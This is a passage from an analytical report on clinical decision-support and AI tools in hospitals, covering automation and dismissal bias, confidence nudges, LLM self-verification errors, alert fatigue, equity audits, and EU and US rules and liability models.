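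The other reading is that the alert led doctors to press for limits on treatment. A homeless patient may have no relative at the bedside to object, and may be too ill to consider those limits himself when the alert arrives. If doctors also assume that his life outside the hospital is not worth much effort to prolong, a high score gives them an occasion to act on it. If he then dies without intensive care, the record will seem to confirm the model's prediction.

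The baseline of 2.7% among seriously ill patients was so low that some increase was probably overdue, but the number of orders alone can't show that care improved. To find out, the hospital would need to know how many orders limited treatment, whether equally ill patients with homes received similar orders, and whether patients agreed with them after recovering enough to reconsider.

The same caution applies to the death rate. If 21 of 1,000 patients die without palliative care in the first period, and doctors move five similar patients to palliative care before they die in the second, the measured rate falls from 2.1% to 1.6% even though nobody has lived longer. There is no evidence that this happened, and a code-status order is not the same as palliative care. But the possibility is a reason to look at all deaths, which did not change significantly in any group.

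*Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk* (2023) compared how well a model that prompts palliative care consultations performed across age, race, ethnicity, insurance and socioeconomic groups at three urban hospitals. This kind of comparison can show whether the model predicts death equally well for each group, but not whether the consultations give patients the care they want.

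### Reminder calls in Cleveland

A randomised trial at MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, comes closest to showing how a machine-learning model can help patients the usual system fails to reach. Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) describes the trial, led by Yasir Tarabichi. The clinic already sent automatic reminders, but many of its patients had poor internet access or did not use the online portal. A model that did not use race estimated each patient's chance of missing an appointment. Between January and September 2022, schedulers phoned a random selection of patients with an estimated chance of at least 15% and offered help such as transport or a remote appointment.

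Black patients who got a call missed 36% fewer appointments than Black patients who did not. Tarabichi adds that minority patients were more likely to answer the phone. No clinician had to judge the score, so automation bias and dismissal bias had little effect.

Randomisation shows that the calls worked, but not how much the model contributed, because the model had flagged the patients in both arms. Its contribution depends on how well it identifies patients who would miss their appointments. Suppose the model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, who would miss 30% of their appointments, while the other 800 would miss 7.5%. If a call prevents 36% of missed appointments in either group, calling the 200 flagged patients would prevent about 22 missed appointments, while calling 200 patients chosen at random would prevent about nine.

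To show that the racial gap narrowed, we would also need to know how the calls affected White patients. If their missed appointments also fell by 36%, the gap would shrink in percentage points but not in relative terms.

How a clinic uses a prediction matters as much as how accurate it is. A clinic could, for example, double-book patients whom a model rates as likely to miss their appointments. If the model gave Black patients higher no-show scores on average, they would more often arrive to find someone else booked at the same time.

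### A uniform rule that delayed care

Fixed responses can also widen differences in care. Older kidney-function equations included a race adjustment, which laboratories applied automatically. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that the adjustment contributed to delays in getting Black patients onto transplant waiting lists.

One widely used equation raised the estimate of kidney function for Black patients by about 16%, and US patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney once their estimate is 20 or lower. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise be 18 got a result of about 21, so he couldn't start accumulating time until his kidneys deteriorated further. Even if his doctor followed the rule and treated every patient with a result of 21 the same way, he would still join the queue later.

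Most of the studies in AHRQ's review that removed the adjustment found more diagnoses of chronic and severe kidney disease among Black patients, which could lead to earlier referrals to specialists and for transplants. Some patients could also become ineligible for a drug or a clinical trial because their estimated kidney function would be too low. Many of these studies recalculated results from existing records, so they show whose eligibility would change but not how many people missed a transplant.

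The care-management algorithm that used cost as a measure of need is the machine-learning counterpart. By contrast, AHRQ gives the Lung Allocation Score, which ranks patients waiting for a lung transplant, as an example of an algorithm that may reduce disparities by standardising care. Standardisation applies the same rule, including any bias in it, to every patient, so it narrows disparities only if the rule measures need fairly.

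### Overlooked patients or less discretion?

| System | Type | Room for discretion | Likeliest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-prevention checklist | Fixed rules | Checklist compulsory, prescription up to the doctor | Less discretion |
| Missed-dose alert | Fixed rule | Educator visits if available, patient may refuse | Same response for all groups |
| Aspirin prompt | Probably fixed rules | Doctor decides | Less discretion, or better notes |
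| Diabetes protocols | Set protocols and checklists | Physicians still decide on treatment | Referral to specialists |
| CHARTwatch | Machine learning | Agreed pathway, with judgement allowed | Unclear |
| Reminder calls | Machine learning | Very little | Finding patients, then a fixed response |

The clearest reductions in these differences came from systems that standardised care, and those systems did not need machine learning. But their task was easier, because when every patient should have an assessment, the system does not have to work out who needs one, and most of the gap comes from variation between doctors. A deterioration warning has to identify patients whose decline staff have not noticed. In the CONCERN trial, the benefit was largest for patients whose main language was not English. This is weak evidence that such a system can help overlooked patients most, and other explanations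 are possible.

For CHARTwatch, the change in code-status orders suggests that the pathway had an effect, because a risk score doesn't include an instruction to discuss resuscitation. It's harder to say why staff took vital signs more often. They may have been responding to patients they would otherwise have missed, or following the pathway for patients they were already worried about.

The evaluation could not settle this because it had no data on how clinicians responded to the alerts. Data on pages alone would not have been enough, because staff can act on a score without receiving a page. Pou-Prom and colleagues describe how CHARTwatch also shows each patient's risk group in the tool that doctors use to organise their teams, and emails the charge nurses twice a day.

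Nearly all of these studies report care by group before and after the system was introduced, but not what clinicians thought before they saw its output or how they responded to it. Viswanadham and colleagues had data on clinicians' responses but did not study whether patients fared better. Many researchers do not compare patient groups at all. The 2026 review cites a survey by Ingraham and colleagues in which only 5 of 84 studies of decision support in surgery reported any analysis of equity.

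Randomised trials are possible even where the stakes are high. In child protection, Grimon and Mills published a field experiment in 2025 that randomised whether social workers had an algorithm's risk score when they assessed reports of maltreatment. A hospital could do the same with a warning system and ask staff how worried they already were about a sample of patients in both arms. If the gap in care closed mainly among patients nobody had been worried about, the model's predictions would explain the improvement. If it closed among patients whom staff had already recognised as ill, the hospital might get the same result from a checklist.

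## Ways of reducing over-reliance and dismissal

A measure that makes clinicians more sceptical of software will usually make them reject some good advice along with the bad. In the earlier yes/no example, the clinician alone is right 75% of the time, and the AI is right 90% of the time for most patients and 70% for a smaller group. Suppose the clinician starts with a RAIR and an RSR of 65% each, and a warning about AI errors changes them to 50% and 80%:

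| | Most patients | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right before the warning | 87.0% | 78.5% |
| Clinician right after the warning | 84.8% | 79.3% |

The warning changes her behaviour equally in both groups, but it helps only the smaller one. In the larger group, the AI could correct her in three times as many cases as it could mislead her.

Some clinicians would gain very little from being more sceptical of AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists abandoned a right answer to follow wrong advice 82 times, but kept a wrong answer despite right advice 1,245 times. Halving the first kind of error would preserve 41 right answers, compared with more than 600 gained by halving the second.

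Evaluations of a remedy should therefore measure both kinds of error separately for each patient group. None of the trials below was designed to compare patient groups, so the remedies' effects on gaps in care must mostly be inferred.

### A traffic light for advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the earlier trial of flawed ChatGPT advice in Pakistan, tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation.

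According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%, so red lights will be rare if the models are overconfident.

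Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed recommendations, they scored about 15 points higher on those. In the earlier trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points on average, so the nudge may have recovered about half of such a loss, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

An average over all six vignettes does not show whether physicians also rejected more good advice. For example, a gain of 20 points on the flawed recommendations and a loss of 5 on the sound ones would average to a gain of 7.5. The nudge would then do net harm with any tool that was wrong less than one time in five, and most tools that hospitals would want to use are probably that accurate.

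The trial also tested the two cues together. Only the light can help a physician tell a bad recommendation from a good one, because the benchmark figure is the same for every case and can only raise or lower trust in general.

### Why the checking models must fail in different places

The light works only if the checking models detect errors that the adviser missed. This was easier in the trial than it would be in a clinic, because the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's text. GPT-5.1 could plausibly detect an inserted error, but it is less likely to detect one it would make itself.

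Suppose the adviser is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and the light also turns red for 9 of the 90 sound recommendations:

| | Red lights | Red lights that mark a real error | Errors among the other recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers catch 8 of the 10 errors | 17 | 8 (47%) | 2 of 83 (2%) |
| Checkers share most errors and catch 2 | 11 | 2 (18%) | 8 of 89 (9%) |

In the second row, a recommendation without a red light is wrong 9% of the time, hardly better than the 10% without any checking, but the absence of a red light would still give physicians a new reason to trust it.

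Models tend to accept their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models answered questions about medical images and then judged whether their own answers were correct. On average, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. Even when a model started again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the same error, or a compatible one, 79% of the time. These were small open-weight models, so the exact rates may not apply to the models in Qazi's trial.

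Models from different companies may share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong. A more accurate checker would therefore make fewer errors, but the adviser might share a larger proportion of them.

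Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. They took two competing answers, identified a visible feature that would distinguish them, and had a fresh copy of the model check for that feature without being given either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. At those rates, the check overturns more wrong answers than right ones only if more than a third of the accepted answers are wrong.

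### Should the AI answer first?

Another approach is to change when the physician sees the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered using ordinary references, submitted their answers to the AI along with the case, and could then revise them.

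| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

This does not show that having the AI go first is safer, because the researchers planted no errors in its advice and the AI alone did better than the unaided physicians, so deferring to it would generally have raised scores. Deferring to a system that is weaker for some patients could lower them. Physicians who answered first also sometimes did worse after seeing the advice. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases, though they rose in 36%.

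The physician also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second, compared with 3% when it went first. This happened even though the researchers had told it to disregard the physician's answers. If the AI only repeats the physician's diagnoses, it cannot correct them. One solution, which the trial did not test, would be to have the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and to hide its result until she has committed to that answer.

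Everett and colleagues credit the design of their system for the gains, because an earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary chatbot found no significant improvement. But only 8% of the physicians in the new trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one, so experience with it may explain some of the difference in results.

### Making clinicians think before they accept

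Cognitive forcing requires clinicians to take a deliberate step before accepting advice, such as writing down their own diagnosis or the evidence against the suggestion. The AI-second group in Everett's trial is one example. Physicians using CORA, the dermatology system, had to answer first and then rate its citations, but they still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. Neither study gave the same wrong advice to other physicians without the forcing step, so we can't tell how much the step protected those who took it.

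A system can also state how certain it is. The nudge trial's rating is the closest tested example. Stating certainty helps if the figures are calibrated, so that about 80% of the recommendations marked 80% certain are right. But good calibration overall can hide poor calibration for one group. If recommendations marked 90% certain are right 92% of the time for nine tenths of patients and 72% of the time for the rest, they are right 90% of the time on average. Physicians would then trust the advice too much for the smaller group, whose recommendations most needed a second look.

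### Withholding doubtful advice

A system that can detect doubtful predictions could hide them and leave those decisions to the clinician. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians in nine US states and cases based on real patients in acute respiratory failure. The AI estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, and the clinicians chose treatments. Some clinicians saw every prediction, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them. Each clinician had also treated three patients without AI.

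The figures cover only the predictions that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful, nearly all of which were wrong:

| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who got treatment for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who went untreated for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

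Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the increase in missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Clinicians may also have thought more readily of the conditions for which the AI still showed a prediction.

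Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may teach people what the message means, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the trial was not designed for this comparison.

A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas a hospital's system would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. Withholding predictions could also widen a gap between patient groups. For example, a model might withhold its prediction for 30% of the treatments that one group needs and 10% of those that another needs. If withholding a prediction raised the rate of missed treatments by 11 percentage points, clinicians would miss about 3.3 more per 100 needed treatments in the first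 group and 1.1 more in the second.

### Sending each case to the better judge

Deferral goes a step further by estimating whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right about a case and giving that one the decision. Everett and colleagues describe a model that Wilder and colleagues (2020) developed to find breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Wilder's team trained it to be most accurate where pathologists were weakest, and to learn when to defer to them.

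Researchers usually evaluate such systems by simulation. They collect the clinicians' and the AI's answers separately and calculate how accurate the pair would be under different rules. This assumes that a clinician who receives a deferred case decides as she would have without any AI, and Jabbour's trial gives reason to doubt it.

Deferral could help a group of patients for whom the clinician is more accurate than the model, but only if the system learns from enough of that group's cases to detect the difference. If it learns only from overall accuracy, it will assign their cases to the model along with everyone else's.

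### Fewer alerts

The usual remedy for alert fatigue is to remove alerts that are rarely useful. *Aligning incentives* argues that AI can make the problem worse when its output appears on an already crowded record screen and takes attention that clinicians need for the decision.

Removing alerts also has a downside, because some of them are correct. Suppose a ward gets 100 type A alerts a week, of which 30 are correct, and 900 type B alerts, of which 18 are correct. Staff act on half of the correct alerts of each type, or 24 a week. If the hospital removes type B, staff lose nine correct alerts a week that they would have acted on, and they must act on 80% of the correct type A alerts to get back to 24. Removal is easier to justify if type B alerts concern minor problems than if they concern fatal ones.

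How often staff accept an alert is a poor guide to whether it should be removed. The New Zealand practices in the earlier study acted on only about a third of the valproate alerts, which protect unborn children. A rule that deleted rarely accepted alerts might have removed that protection. Before deleting an alert, a hospital should check how often it is correct, how serious the problem is and which patients it concerns. It could then switch the alert off on some wards before removing it everywhere, to see whether staff respond more to the remaining alerts.

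### Thresholds for each group

The case for using different thresholds is strongest when the same score corresponds to different real risks in different groups. Suppose a hospital wants to act when a patient's real risk reaches 15%. If patients in group A reach that risk at a score of 15%, but patients in group B reach it at a score of 10%, a single threshold of 15% will miss patients in group B whose real risk is high enough to act on. Lowering group B's threshold to 10% would flag patients in both groups at the same real risk.

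The case is weaker if the scores are already accurate for both groups and the hospital only wants equal flag rates or equal sensitivity. Patients with the same risk would then get different care. As in the earlier threshold example, a group can also lose more responses because of the extra false alarms than it gains from the extra flags.

Separate thresholds are also difficult to use in practice. A hospital can't set a reliable threshold for a group with few recorded cases, and if the records understate the group's illness, the new threshold will be wrong too. Race and ethnicity are crude categories, and a rule that uses them openly carries legal risk. It is usually better to correct the model, for example with a better label, and to use a separate threshold only temporarily, while tracking how staff respond to the group's alerts.

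### An audit for one hospital

Testing the model alone would miss most of these problems because, as *MDEF-AI* argues, systems with identical technical performance can lead to entirely different outcomes.

The log already suggested for detecting feedback loops records the model's output, whether the clinician saw it, her own opinion and her action. An audit also needs the patient's eventual diagnosis, as judged by reviewers who have not seen the AI's output. First opinions from a random sample of cases are enough. From this log, the hospital can calculate four measures for each patient group:

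| Measure | Cases it uses | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| RSR | Clinician first right, advice wrong | Over-reliance |
| RAIR | Clinician first wrong, advice right | Dismissal of good advice |
| Response to correct alerts | Patients with the condition and an alert | Dismissal or alert fatigue |
| Care for unflagged patients in need | A random sample of patients without an alert | Omission errors |

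According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012 to measure automation bias by counting the cases in which wrong advice had overturned a clinician's correct first judgement. Dividing that count by the total number of cases in which the clinician was right at first and the advice was wrong gives 1 minus the RSR. A hospital should publish both the count and the total, because 1,200 out of 3,400 is the same percentage as 12 out of 34 but much stronger evidence.

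Small groups are the main obstacle. In the CORA study, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong in 6.5% of decisions. At that rate, if a hospital logged 10,000 decisions a year and 5% concerned patients from one minority group, it would have about 32 cases from which to calculate that group's RSR. If the result were 65%, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 48% to 81%.

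The hospital would need about 90 such cases from this group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 65% in other patients to 50% there. To get them, it would have to log 1,400 of the group's decisions, or 28,000 decisions in all. These cases are about ten times rarer with an AI as accurate as PulmoFoundation, the lung pathology model, so the hospital would then need to log about 280,000 decisions in all.

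The hospital can reduce these numbers by asking for first opinions more often in small groups, combining several years of data, or pooling its results with other hospitals that use the same system. However, pooling may hide a problem that exists at only one hospital. Until there are enough cases, the hospital should report the confidence interval and not treat the absence of a significant difference as proof of equal care.

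### What the law asks of the reviewer

An AHRQ brief describes the clinician as "the final filter" for AI output and notes that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. Legal responsibility may change how they review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. The article does not mention dismissal bias. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, as Qazi's first trial of trained physicians showed.

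These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules take effect on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include emergency triage, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

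AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces a 2024 US federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, for healthcare providers that receive federal money. The rule forbids them to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of decision support tools, including simple calculators as well as AI. They must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule sets no standard for how carefully an individual clinician must check a recommendation.

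According to Luan, Singh and Dai's *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), the rule was still in force in October 2026. However, the government is less likely to enforce it against unintended discrimination. A 2025 executive order told agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, where a policy harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a further rule that removed the disparate-impact test from the health department's regulations under Title VI, a separate civil rights law.

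Under the FDA's guidance on decision support, exempt software must let clinicians check the basis of a recommendation, but the guidance does not require them to do so.

### When liability discourages use

Luan and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when physicians are liable for errors by an AI that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. A physician chooses between two treatments, one of which is right. Before consulting the AI, she estimates the probability that the first treatment is right, and across patients this estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. She consults the AI only when she is unsure enough for its advice to be worth the cost.

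Let *ρ* be the AI's accuracy for a group, *k* the net cost to the physician of using it, and *L* the weight she gives to liability when she follows a wrong recommendation. Both *k* and *L* are fractions of the benefit of the right treatment. The share of patients for whom she consults the AI is then:

2*ρ* − 1 − 2*k* − 2(1 − *ρ*)*L*

Here is an example with *k* = 0.05:

| | AI accuracy | Liability *L* | Share of patients for whom she consults the AI |
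|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 90% | 0 | 70% |
| Disadvantaged group, no liability | 80% | 0 | 50% |
| Disadvantaged group, with liability | 80% | 0.5 | 30% |
| Disadvantaged group, after the developer improves the AI | 88% | 0.5 | 54% |

A rule meant to protect disadvantaged patients can therefore reduce their access to a tool that would have helped them. Higher liability reverses this effect, because the developer earns money each time a physician uses the AI and so has a reason to improve it for the neglected group. If liability is high enough, the developer makes the AI equally accurate for both groups.

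Requiring by law that the AI be equally accurate for both groups does not necessarily help. Improving the AI for the disadvantaged group costs more, so the developer may meet the requirement mostly by making it less accurate for everyone else. The disadvantaged group can also be worse off if physicians earn a fee for each use and consult the AI for patients who gain too little from it. If using the AI earns physicians nothing and harms their reputation, the requirement benefits the disadvantaged group in this model.

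The result depends on the physician knowing how accurate the AI is for each group, but two thirds of the clinicians in the 2023 respiratory-failure experiment did not know that an AI could be biased in this way. It also depends on her following the AI whenever she consults it, so the model includes neither automation bias nor dismissal bias. Luan and colleagues place liability on the individual physician and remove it when accuracy is equal, but the federal rule does neither. They also leave out malpractice law, which could penalise a physician for ignoring good advice.

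Still, the model includes a kind of underuse that doesn't appear in override records. If a physician never opens the tool for certain patients, she has no advice to reject. A hospital's audit should therefore also count how often clinicians consult the AI for similar patients in each group.
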